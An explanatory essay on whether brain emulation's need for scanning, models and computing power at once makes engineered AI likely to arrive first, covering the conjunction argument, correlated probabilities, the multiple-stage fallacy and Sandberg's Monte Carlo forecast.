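# Does brain emulation's need for scanning, models and computing power all at once mean that engineered AI arrives first?

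## What is the argument that brain emulation needs everything at once?

Whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into a computer and running the copy. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning one brain's structure in detail, then building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Emulation is usually compared with *engineered AI*, which people design and train without copying a brain. Either could in principle lead to machines that do what human minds do. According to the *conjunction argument*, engineered AI will probably get there first, because emulation needs a detailed scan, accurate models of cells and synapses, and enough computing power, and it fails if any one of these is missing.

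Most researchers seem not to expect emulation to produce the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person in all areas), according to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* Opinion has varied by community, though. Bostrom and Müller once asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that emulation got 0% among the hundred most cited AI authors and 46% among people attending AGI conferences.

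### From a brain to a running copy

Scanning starts with a dead brain, which technicians fix chemically to preserve its fine structure. They cut the tissue into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. The Oxford workshop settled on a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres because the thinnest nerve fibres can measure 50 nanometres across or less. The process destroys the brain, so if a scan misses something important, the same brain can't be scanned again.

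Software then lines up the images, corrects distortions, traces each neuron's branches through the stack and picks out the synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to one another. This produces a complete wiring diagram, called a *connectome*. Simulating the brain also requires numbers for how each cell and synapse behaves (how readily a neuron fires, how strongly a synapse passes a signal on) and equations that update everything from moment to moment. A computer has to run those equations for billions of cells. Finally, the model needs a body, simulated or robotic, and some surroundings, because a brain without senses or muscles has nothing to respond to.

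None of this requires a theory of how brains produce thought, which is much of emulation's appeal. The economist Robin Hanson, interviewed by John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, compares emulation to moving an old program to a new computer. You can study the program, guess how it works and write your own version. Or you can write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the program without understanding it. Sandberg and Bostrom agree up to a point, but concede that some understanding is unavoidable, since someone has to know which data are worth collecting.

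They also identify an assumption on which the whole project rests, *scale separation*, which is that below some level of detail the small-scale workings stop mattering individually and a simpler summary will do. If no such level exists, emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll, most workshop participants guessed that it lies somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of cells. Where it lies affects how fine the scan must be and how much computing the model needs.

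### Emulation and simulation

The argument depends on the distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, and an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail.

Sandberg and Bostrom define emulation formally. Suppose a brain's state x changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for inputs I, and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own update rule F and output rule G, simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, from the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain only if F and f are also the same rule, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. This condition excludes systems that match the brain's outputs only because G was chosen to produce them. Taken strictly, the definition also excludes chaotic systems, in which tiny differences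 grow over time, and the brain very plausibly contains chaotic dynamics. They therefore suggest a weaker test, that the model's error should be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, using the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

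This is why emulation cannot skip the scan. A system trained on everything a person ever wrote might be very useful and might even pass for that person in conversation, but it would be engineered AI.

Some projects fall between engineered AI and emulation. *Brain-like AI* borrows principles from the brain without copying any one brain. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, calls this "neuromorphic AGI" and calls engineered AI "de novo AGI". He places a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between brain-like AI and emulation.

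### What counts as arriving first

The milestone that matters here is *transformative capability*, the point at which the technology can do most of the work that people do, at a price that makes it worth using. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies or small fish, could arrive within the decade. A first demonstration such as a working fly emulation would be a scientific landmark, but it would change very little outside neuroscience.

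Hanson sets a similar bar. His "age of em" ("em" is his word for an emulated person) begins when emulations are cheap enough to displace humans in almost all jobs. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, roughly estimates that emulations start to compete with human workers when a human-level emulation costs about a million dollars. The first human emulation could come years before emulations are cheap enough to transform the economy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, estimates that one human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips and run at up to about five times human speed. By the memo's estimate, it would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, which hardly any employer could afford.

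Engineered AI has to meet the same standard. A program that beats every human at one task has not arrived either.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. An emulation works only if scanning, models and computing power are all good enough at the same time. (Empirical.)
2. Nobody knows when each of them will be good enough. (Empirical.)
3. Engineered AI can advance on any single front: faster hardware or a better algorithm can carry it forward without the other. (Empirical.)
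4. A technology that has to wait for several uncertain things will probably arrive later than one that can move ahead on any of several. (Probability.)
5. So engineered AI will probably reach transformative capability before emulation does. (Conclusion.)

Laboratory work could overturn the empirical premises, for example by showing that a crude scan is enough or that a good model can fill in what the scan missed. The probability premise implies nothing about dates without two further assumptions. The first is that the requirements do not all tend to be met at about the same time, because if they do, needing several of them adds little delay. The second is about how hard engineered AI is, because emulation would still arrive first if its three requirements were all met in the 2040s and engineered AI's single requirement were met in 2100.

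The claim about single fronts also confuses improving engineered AI with completing it. Better hardware alone may well improve engineered AI, but it doesn't follow that hardware alone could complete it. Eth holds that engineered AI needs both computing hardware and AI research, and that the two together are enough. So engineered AI also needs more than one thing at once, though fewer than brain emulation does.

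### Where the premises come from

The idea that brain emulation requires several capabilities goes back at least to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which names three main ones: scanning brains, interpreting the scans to build a model, and simulating the model. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation was easier to forecast than AI, because it had a well-defined goal and seemed reachable by extending existing methods, while AI research had no clear measure of how far it was from success. They did not use the list to argue that AI would arrive first, but they did say a forecast should help assess the chance that AI would overtake emulation.

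Anna Salamon discussed these requirements in relation to which technology comes first in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk at the AGI-11 conference in 2011 that was joint work with Carl Shulman. Both then worked for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later released the recording and transcript (MIRI, 2014). Salamon named hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as the three major inputs to emulation. She wanted to know whether anyone could make emulation come first, since she thought it might be a safer base from which to build AI. Hardware looked hard to speed up and imaging looked open to automation, which left computational neuroscience as the most likely bottleneck (the requirement that arrives last and so sets the date for emulation). She said she was least certain about this part of the talk, partly because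 all three inputs also speed up brain-like AI.

### Three requirements, or two, or twenty

Later authors have drawn up the list differently. For example, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) name four technologies in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, and Sandberg's forecasting model has four conditions, but the two lists differ.

| List | Requirements | Not a separate item |
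|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Scan the brain; interpret the scan as a model; simulate the model, its body and its surroundings | Budget; recordings from living brains |
| Sandberg | Computing power; a project that can pay for it; scanning; neuroscience | Body; recordings from living brains |
| Eth and colleagues | Scan the brain; translate the scan into a model; run the model; simulate a body and environment | Budget |
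| Zanichelli and colleagues | Record brain activity; map brain structure; emulate and embody | Budget; computing power |
| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* | Scanning; "functionalization", the rules by which neurons compute and change | Budget; computing power; body |

The number of capabilities emulation requires is a poor measure of its difficulty, because the number depends on how finely they are divided. The roadmap lists three capabilities and also breaks them down into twenty smaller ones, from fixing the tissue to storing the finished model. Anyone estimating odds from a count of requirements first has to decide which ones could delay the rest.

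Budget probably isn't a separate requirement. In Sandberg's model, a project has between a million and a billion dollars for computing, and the hardware requirement is met once that sum buys enough computing power. Budget and hardware therefore share one date, and emulation arrives at the latest of the dates for hardware, scanning and neuroscience. The model leaves out the cost of scanning, as Sandberg points out. Money may matter more for scanning, since Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a field scattered across academic laboratories that would need to industrialise its whole pipeline to reach human scale.

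Eth, Foust and Whale are right to include a simulated body among the requirements, because a model without one is incomplete. But the body is unlikely to be the last requirement met. The roadmap notes that computer games, virtual reality and medical simulation already pay for progress in simulating bodies and environments, whether or not anyone attempts an emulation.

The main substantive difference between the lists is whether emulation requires recordings of living brain activity. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that researchers could get most of what they need from preserved tissue, with the help of separate experiments on neurons. Eth doubts this. He argues that so much of the brain's processing happens inside cells that emulation will probably need nanoscale probes that can observe synapses at work in a living brain, on a large scale. Those probes did not exist when he wrote, and if he is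 right, they are a further and very demanding requirement.

Zanichelli and colleagues take a position between these. They consider recordings necessary both for setting a model's parameters and for checking its behaviour, but they do not expect anyone to record every neuron in a large brain. They plan to learn how to predict function from structure in small animals, where near-complete recording is feasible, and then apply this to scans of larger brains. The field would then make most of the recordings in advance, and the person being copied would not have to supply them all.

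The LessWrong memo has the shortest list of requirements: a scan and functionalization. It compares the scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, the learned numbers that make one network different from another, and functionalization to the rules for running and updating the network. Either is useless without the other. The memo leaves out computing power because it treats it as a running cost, which makes sense for a technology that might be technically possible but too expensive to use. Computing power must be included when the question is about transformative capability, because an emulation that costs tens of thousands of dollars an hour does not meet that standard.

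That restores the three requirements of the conjunction argument, and Hanson names the same three: cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and models of how every kind of brain cell processes signals. But in *Researcher Returns Diminish* he argues that emulations will come before human-level AI built by the usual methods, even if emulations take many centuries, because at past rates of progress engineered AI should take centuries too. Engineered AI has since progressed much faster than he extrapolated, but AISafety.info lists him as still holding in 2024 that emulations will come first. His position shows that someone can accept everything the argument says about emulation and still reject its conclusion, because they think engineered AI is too difficult to arrive first.

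## How much does needing several things at once lower the odds?

Emulation is at most as likely to arrive by a given year as the least likely of its requirements. The more the requirements tend to arrive together, the closer its odds are to that limit.

The exact rule for combining them is the *chain rule*. Let A be "scanning is good enough by 2060", B the same for models, and C the same for computing power. Then

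P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

where P(B given A) is the chance of B in those futures where A has already happened. The chain rule always holds. A simpler formula, P(A) × P(B) × P(C), holds if the requirements are independent, so that the arrival of one tells you nothing about the others.

Suppose scanning, models and computing power each have a 50% chance of arriving. If they are independent, the chance of getting all three is 12.5%. If they always arrive together, it is 50%, which is the maximum. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this limit the conjunction rule and point out that it holds whether or not the events are independent. The minimum is the sum of the three chances minus two, or zero if that is negative. At 50% each, the minimum is zero. At 80% each, the minimum is 40%, independence gives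 51%, and the maximum is 80%. A joint chance below the independent figure would mean that the requirements hinder each other, for instance by competing for the same money.

So two people can assign the same probability to each requirement and still differ fourfold on the probability of emulation, 12.5% against 50%, because they disagree about how correlated the requirements are.

### From odds to dates

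The conjunction argument is about which technology comes first, so it depends on dates as well as odds. If scanning, models and computing power arrive at dates T1, T2 and T3, emulation arrives with the last of them, at max(T1, T2, T3). The chance that emulation has arrived by a given year is therefore the chance that all three have.

Take an invented example in which each arrival date follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 2060 and standard deviation 15 years. Each requirement then has about a two-thirds chance of arriving between 2045 and 2075. To make the dates correlated, build each one from a shared part and a private part:

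Ti = 2060 + 15 × (√r × F + √(1 − r) × Ei)

F and the three E's are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. F stands for whatever speeds up or holds back all three fields, and Ei for chance events that affect only field i. The correlation between any two of the dates is r, which lies between 0 and 1. Changing r doesn't change how uncertain each date is.

Because F shifts all three dates equally, it shifts the last one by the same amount, and on average that shift is zero. The delay comes entirely from the private parts:

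expected date of emulation = 2060 + 15 × √(1 − r) × m

Here m is the average value of the largest of three independent standard normal numbers. Two such numbers are 2/√π, or about 1.128, apart on average. For any three numbers, the three pairwise gaps add up to twice the distance from smallest to largest, so that distance averages (3 × 2/√π) / 2, or about 1.693. The bell curve is symmetrical, so the largest number is on average half that distance above the mean, which makes m about 0.846.

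Finch (2019), in *Moments of Maximum*, reaches the same value through a longer derivation. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, show more generally how to derive the equally correlated case from the independent one.

The shared part, F, can also be used to calculate the chance that all three requirements arrive by 2060. Once F is fixed, each requirement has the same chance p of arriving by then. The remaining uncertainty is in the private parts, which are independent, so all three arrive with chance p³. Averaging p³ over all the values F might take gives the joint chance. If r = 0, F has no effect, p is always one half, and the joint chance is one eighth. If r = 1, F fully determines the outcome, p is either 0 or 1, and the joint chance is one half. If r = 0.5, the shared and private parts have equal weight, p is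 equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the joint chance is one quarter. For other correlations, the exact joint chance is 1/8 + (3/4π) × arcsin r, the equal-correlation case of the formula in SAS's *Compute the orthant probability for the 4-D multivariate normal distribution*.

| Correlation r | Expected date of emulation | All three by 2045 | All three by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2073 | 0.4% | 12.5% |
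| 0.5 | 2069 | 3% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 2066 | 7% | 35% |
| 1 | 2060 | 16% | 50% |

For r = 0.5, the chain rule also gives 25%, as 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4. The first requirement has an even chance of arriving by 2060. Its arrival would be evidence that progress is going well, which raises the second's chance to two thirds. If both arrive, the third's chance rises to three quarters. Multiplying 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 ignores that evidence.

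Correlation affects the chance of early emulation much more than it affects the expected date. A correlation of 0.5 removes less than a third of the delay, and halving the delay takes a correlation of 0.75. But raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 makes emulation by 2045 about eight times as likely, though it only doubles the chance by 2060.

Even if the three requirements are fully independent, needing all of them delays emulation by about 13 years, which is less than the 15-year standard deviation for a single requirement. Misjudging how hard scanning is could easily matter more than needing all three.

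Most of the delay remains if one requirement is uncorrelated with the other two, even when those two tend to advance together. Finch also gives a formula for unequal correlations, which replaces m√(1 − r) with (√(1 − r12) + √(1 − r13) + √(1 − r23)) / (2√π). If models and computing power have a correlation of 0.8 and scanning is uncorrelated with both, the expected date is 2070, only about two years earlier than if all three were independent.

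The example assumes that every requirement arrives eventually. But emulation might be impossible, if the brain has no level of detail below which a summary is enough. If so, it has no expected date. To account for this possibility, anyone using the model has to multiply every percentage in the table by the chance that emulation is possible.

### When one requirement is much later than the others

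The delay is largest when the requirements have the same expected date, which is perhaps unlikely. Suppose instead that two requirements have a mean of 2050 and the third has a mean of 2080, all with a standard deviation of 10 years and all independent. The third then arrives last about 97% of the time, and the expected date of emulation is about two months after the third's expected date of 2080. The chance that the third has arrived by 2080 is 50%, and the chance that all three have is 49.9%.

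The other two requirements add more to the expected delay when the slowest one lags them by less. With the same 10-year standard deviation, needing all three adds about eight and a half years if they share a mean, about three if one lags the others by ten years, and almost nothing if one lags by thirty.

The early years are a partial exception. By 2060 the late requirement has a 2.3% chance of having arrived, and needing the other two as well lowers that to 1.6%. But both numbers are small because the late requirement is hard to meet, so an argument based on them is an argument that this one requirement is hard. That may be a good argument, but it needs evidence about the late requirement, and leaving out the other two wouldn't change its conclusion.

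Needing scanning, models and computing power all at once lowers the odds that brain emulation arrives first most when nobody can say which of the three will be ready last. The more confident someone is that a particular one will be last, the less the need for the other two lowers those odds.

### Two, three, four or twenty requirements

The number of requirements a forecaster lists strongly affects the result. The next table uses the earlier example with a mean of 2060 and a standard deviation of 15 years.

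| Requirements | Expected date, r = 0 | All by 2060, r = 0 | Expected date, r = 0.5 | All by 2060, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2068 | 25% | 2066 | 33% |
| 3 | 2073 | 12.5% | 2069 | 25% |
| 4 | 2075 | 6% | 2071 | 20% |
| 20 | 2088 | 1 in a million | 2080 | 5% |

If each of the twenty smaller capabilities in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap had an independent 50% chance of arriving by 2060, the chance of emulation by then would be about one in a million. If the capabilities had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, it would be one in twenty-one. Adding requirements changes the estimated arrival date much less than the odds, since each one adds less delay than the one before. The model of dates is therefore less likely to give an absurd answer by accident, which is a reason to prefer it to a product of percentages.

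Dividing a requirement into parts doesn't make it harder to meet. Suppose scanning has a 50% chance by 2060, and someone splits it into fixing, cutting, imaging and storing. The four chances, each conditional on the ones before, must still multiply to 50%, which makes them about 84% each if they are equal. A forecaster who assigns 50% to each part instead lowers the estimate for scanning to about 6% without any new evidence.

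### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this happens all the time. In a 2016 Facebook post he named it the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which you list the stages on the way to an outcome, give each a probability, multiply them, and end up with a small number. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver named six stages and explained, in the passage excerpted in HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), that a 50% chance of surviving each gives 2%.

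After Trump passed the first four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at about 74%.

Yudkowsky blames three mistakes, the first of which is multiplying unconditional probabilities. A Trump who had already got through four stages was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August, so Silver should have used the stronger candidate's chances for the later stages. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this find it hard to update far enough on a success they have only imagined.

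He also objects to leaving out alternative routes, since an outcome may not need every stage on the list. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference page on the idea, applies this to Silver's last stage, a fight at the party convention. That fight never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates.

The remaining mistake arises because people prefer middling probabilities. The markets' 74% implied about 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, but such numbers sound overconfident when no market supports them. If nobody will assign a stage 90%, adding stages can push the estimated odds of anything towards zero, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add them.

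All three could affect a forecast of emulation. If computing power is still too weak in 2060, that may be because technology in general has stalled, in which case scanning has probably stalled too. A forecaster who treats the two as independent counts the same stall twice. As for alternative routes, a better model might make up for a cruder scan, or a finer scan for a weaker model. In the extreme case, where emulation needed computing power and at least one of the other two, and each had an independent 50% chance, the odds would be 37.5% instead of 12.5%. Substitution is unlikely to be that complete, but any amount of it raises the odds.

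*Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of AI software that makes pictures from written descriptions. A sceptic could have divided the problem of making art that people enjoy into many sub-problems and multiplied the odds of solving each. The sub-problems weren't independent, so the combined odds would have been misleading.

*We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes a retrospective in which Silver wrote that 2% or 5% was too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Six stages at 70% each give 12%, so his method could have produced a number he later thought reasonable, and the problem was the 50% he gave each stage. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that he also cautioned that it is hard to judge a probabilistic forecast from a single event, so one surprising nomination is weak evidence against the general method.

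Yudkowsky's other example involves emulation. The programmer Jeff Kaufman had estimated the odds that cryonics would work, meaning that someone frozen after death would one day live again. He had in mind scanning the frozen brain and emulating it. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

Kaufman's reply is persuasive on the main charge. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) he points out that each of his probabilities was already conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. For example, he thought it unlikely that running the emulation would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would very likely have cheap, powerful computers. This is the correct way to apply the chain rule to computing power. He had also considered alternative routes, and put the chance of reviving the body itself below 0.1%.

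He admits that it is hard to imagine several successes in a row and fully absorb what they would imply. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post gives an example from the same estimate. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that everything to do with getting frozen and staying frozen would go well. If it did, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also improve the odds of nearly every later step. Probably no one can make adjustments like this across some thirty separate guesses.

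Kaufman still recommends the method because it makes people think through the steps, and because businesses use it with fair success to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something. The business example is weaker support than it seems, because a business can count how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, so its probabilities are conditional and measured. We have no such counts for attempts to build emulations. Thinking through the steps is still useful, because people who skip them tend to make the opposite mistake.

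### People also overrate conjunctions

When asked directly how likely it is that several things will all happen, people usually answer too high. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between gambles. One paid if a single draw from a bag of half red marbles came up red, a 50% chance. Another paid if seven draws in a row came up red from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble put back before the next draw. Most people preferred the second gamble, though its chance of paying was 48%. They also preferred the single draw to a gamble with a 52% chance, which paid for at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red. In both comparisons, people seem to have relied too much on the probability of a single draw when judging the seven-draw gamble.

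These gaps are only a couple of percentage points, but later work found larger ones. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) had 29 students watch repeated draws from boxes of solid and striped marbles, then estimate the chance of drawing a given marble from one box and of drawing two given marbles from two boxes. On average, their estimates were 3 or 4 percentage points too high for single draws and 17 or 18 points too high for pairs. More practice helped the students rank the pairs correctly but did not change the overestimate, whereas memory aids for the single-box probabilities reduced it.

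The explanation they favour is that people average the two chances, giving more weight to the smaller, instead of multiplying them. If one draw has a 50% chance and the other 80%, the chance of both is 40%. Averaging with four fifths of the weight on the smaller gives 56%, but the chance of both can't be higher than 50%.

Tversky and Kahneman found that people routinely judge a combination of things to be more probable than one of its parts when the parts make a good story. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated each statement on a scale, and 36% of them still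 made the mistake.

Their test of forecasters is closer to the question of emulation. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding a requirement more than tripled the estimate because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

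A causal link seems to be part of what misleads people. In another of their problems, 58% of respondents thought a man picked at random was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the problem paired one man's heart attack with the age of a second, unrelated man.

A forecast of emulation can easily become such a story. Better microscopes give better scans, better scans give better models, and faster computers run them. Each step makes the next more believable, and the whole story may feel more probable than its least probable step. But Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, note that this error is very rare for some events and reaches 80% or more for others. They attribute it to random noise in otherwise sound reasoning. The experiments don't establish that any particular forecaster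 of emulation is too optimistic.

### Which mistake threatens which version of the argument

These experiments don't contradict Yudkowsky, because the two mistakes come from different procedures. People tend to overestimate the probability that everything happens when they judge the whole at a glance. They tend to underestimate it when they judge the parts separately and multiply, if the parts are correlated or if they rate the likely parts as less likely than they are.

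Multiplying the probabilities of several requirements to get a small number, as one version of the conjunction argument does, risks the multiple-stage fallacy. Three requirements at 50% each give 12.5% if they are independent, but the joint probability is twice that if their correlation is 0.5 and nearly three times that if it is 0.8. The error grows with the number of requirements. Anyone who argues this way has to defend the conditional probabilities and explain why the list has three items and not two or ten.

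The marble and forecasting experiments lend support to a more modest version of the argument, directed at optimists. Suppose someone believes that scanning, models and computing power are each due around 2060 and concludes that emulation is too. They have mistaken the date of a typical requirement for the date of the last one. In the worked example, the right answer is 2069 even with a correlation of 0.5, and 2060 is right only if the three dates are perfectly correlated. This version doesn't depend on tiny probabilities and holds even with a fair amount of correlation, but it implies a delay of years or a decade, not that emulation is out of reach.

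If the argument depends on a single bottleneck, neither mistake weakens it much. The other requirements would then be nearly certain to be ready in time, so multiplying by their probabilities would change the odds little, and so would any correlation between them. A wrong estimate for the one hard requirement, or a way around it, would weaken the argument.

The other half of the argument is that engineered AI can advance on any of several fronts. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes an error that this reasoning is open to. A long list of alternative routes can make an outcome look nearly certain, just as a long list of required stages can make one look improbable. Three independent routes with a 50% chance each give an 87.5% chance that at least one works. That chance falls to 75% if the routes have a correlation of 0.5, and to 50%, the same as for a single route,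 if they all succeed or fail together.

Correlation therefore narrows the gap by making the later expected date earlier and the earlier one later. Suppose two technologies depend on the same three advances, each with a mean arrival date of 2060 and a standard deviation of 15 years. One technology needs all three advances, while the other needs any one. If the advances are independent, the expected dates for the technologies are 2073 and 2047, about 25 years apart. With a correlation of 0.5 they are 2069 and 2051, and with a correlation of 1 both technologies arrive on the same date.

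## What do forecasts built on joint requirements predict?

In 2014 Sandberg used rough estimates to forecast when emulation would arrive, assuming that it arrives when the last of its requirements is met. He ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the result, to see how widely the results vary. In half of the runs where emulation arrived at all, it arrived before 2064. That date depends heavily on his assumptions about computers.

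### How the model works

Sandberg first draws a level of detail, which determines how much computing power an emulation needs. The draw is centred on electrophysiology and varies by about one level either way. At that level, a model tracks voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron. Moving one level either way changes the computing power needed at least a thousandfold, according to earlier estimates by Sandberg and Bostrom. They estimated that a real-time human emulation would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second with simple spiking neurons, 10²² with electrophysiology, and 10²⁵ if it also tracked the concentrations of chemicals in each compartment.

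Sandberg next draws a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars, with each tenfold step equally likely. He then forecasts computing power per dollar to find when that budget buys enough. For each run, he resamples a historical dataset published by Koh and Magee in 2006 and fits an S-curve to it, which climbs steeply and then levels off. In some runs the curve levels off too early and the budget never buys enough computing power.

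Sandberg assumes that the other two requirements share a starting point, a random moment in the 30 years after 2014 when brain scanning shifts from small exploratory projects to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. Scanning then takes a further ten years on average, with a standard deviation of ten, and he flips the sign of any negative draw. He regards scanning as engineering and expects it to take about as long as sequencing the human genome did.

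Neuroscience, which here means turning a scan into a running model, begins at the same moment but has a standard deviation of 30 years. Sandberg calls this the hardest part to estimate. Forecasters usually look at how long similar projects took, but nobody will know which projects are similar until much of the work is done.

### What the runs produced

In 100,000 runs of the model, the median arrival year for brain emulation was 2064. A quarter of the successful runs reached it by 2053 and three quarters by 2080, but only 2.4% did so before 2040. These figures leave out the 20% of runs in which computers never became powerful enough. Counting those runs as failures lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%.

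Even the 40% rests on the assumption that emulation is possible. Sandberg assumes that someone can solve the problem of interpreting scans, and doesn't estimate the probability. He also warns against reading the 20% as a serious estimate of failure, since it follows from current guesses about brains and computing trends.

Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

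Under his assumptions, scanning alone would be ready in about 2040, some 24 years before the median date for emulation. Research on scanning starts in 2029 on average, the middle of the 30-year window, and takes an average of 11.7 years to succeed. The second average is a little over ten years because making the negative draws positive raises it.

Most of those 24 years come from hardware and neuroscience being slower or more uncertain in their own right, rather than from the need for three things at once. In 92% of the successful runs, another requirement was met after scanning, so dropping the scanning requirement would not have changed the date.

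Sandberg also ran the model with older computing data, published by Nordhaus in 2001, and with an exponential curve instead of the S-curve.

| Hardware forecast | Median | Middle half of dates | Never enough hardware | Last to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% |
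| Exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None | Usually hardware |

Among runs that succeed, the median date for emulation is earlier with the Nordhaus data than with the Koh and Magee data. But 51% of the Nordhaus runs never succeed, so the chance of emulation by 2059 is just under 25%, compared with roughly 30% with the Koh and Magee data. The median is earlier because the low ceiling on computing removes runs that would have succeeded late.

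The exponential gives dates about fifty years later than the S-curve, even though it has no ceiling and hardware therefore always reaches the required level eventually. The dates are later because a single exponential has to follow the slow average growth of the whole historical record, while an S-curve can follow the faster growth after 2000.

All three versions make the same assumptions about brains, scanners and neuroscience and differ only in the hardware curve, which moves the median by up to 56 years. In the previous section's worked example, having three independent requirements instead of one moved the expected date by 13 years.

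### Links between the requirements

The shared research start is the only link between requirements in the model. If industrial scanning begins late, scanning and neuroscience are both late. The stated spreads imply a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 between their dates. Hardware is independent of both, so the three dates are close to fully independent.

Sandberg says that a better version of the model might include feedback between scanning and neuroscience, since each speeds up the other. The model also omits the effect of budget on scanning, so a rich project gets a bigger computer but not earlier scans. Including both effects would raise the correlation between the requirements, so the 2.4% chance of emulation before 2040 is probably too low, even if every other assumption is right.

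Other simplifications make the dates too early as estimates of when emulation becomes transformative. The model counts emulation as having arrived when one emulation runs at human speed, on computers that may cost a billion dollars. When hardware is the bottleneck, the first emulation uses up the whole budget, so emulations could remain too expensive to compete with human workers for years. The model also ignores the cost of energy, although in most of the model's runs an emulation needs far more power than a brain, and in some it needs more than the world's electricity production in 2010.

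In runs where neuroscience comes last, computers have had decades to get cheaper, so a single breakthrough can make huge numbers of emulations affordable at once. Sandberg points out that there might be little warning, because the field would have looked stuck for a long time. When hardware comes last, by contrast, emulations of smaller animals would come first and show that the method works.

He describes the exercise as mostly a combination of his own guesses, to be taken "with a great deal of salt". It is useful because anyone who disagrees with a guess can replace it.

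### How the assumptions have held up

Twelve years of data on computing are now available. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that the computing performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, equivalent to tenfold every 5.8 years. Nvidia's GB300 chip is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 chip from 2016, which also works out at about 49% a year.

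In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom used two growth rates for computing per dollar, tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. A million dollars would buy enough computing for a spiking-neuron emulation by 2019 at the faster rate and by 2042 at the slower one. By Epoch AI's figures, a million dollars bought about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at 16-bit precision at the end of 2025. That is about eleven times too little, so the 2019 forecast was wrong.

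The same figures can be used to update a typical run of the 2014 model with today's chips. Emulation at the electrophysiology level requires 10²² operations per second, so with the middle budget of about $32 million, each dollar would have to buy about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 9 × 10¹⁰. If that amount grew 49% a year, it would reach the required level in about 2046.

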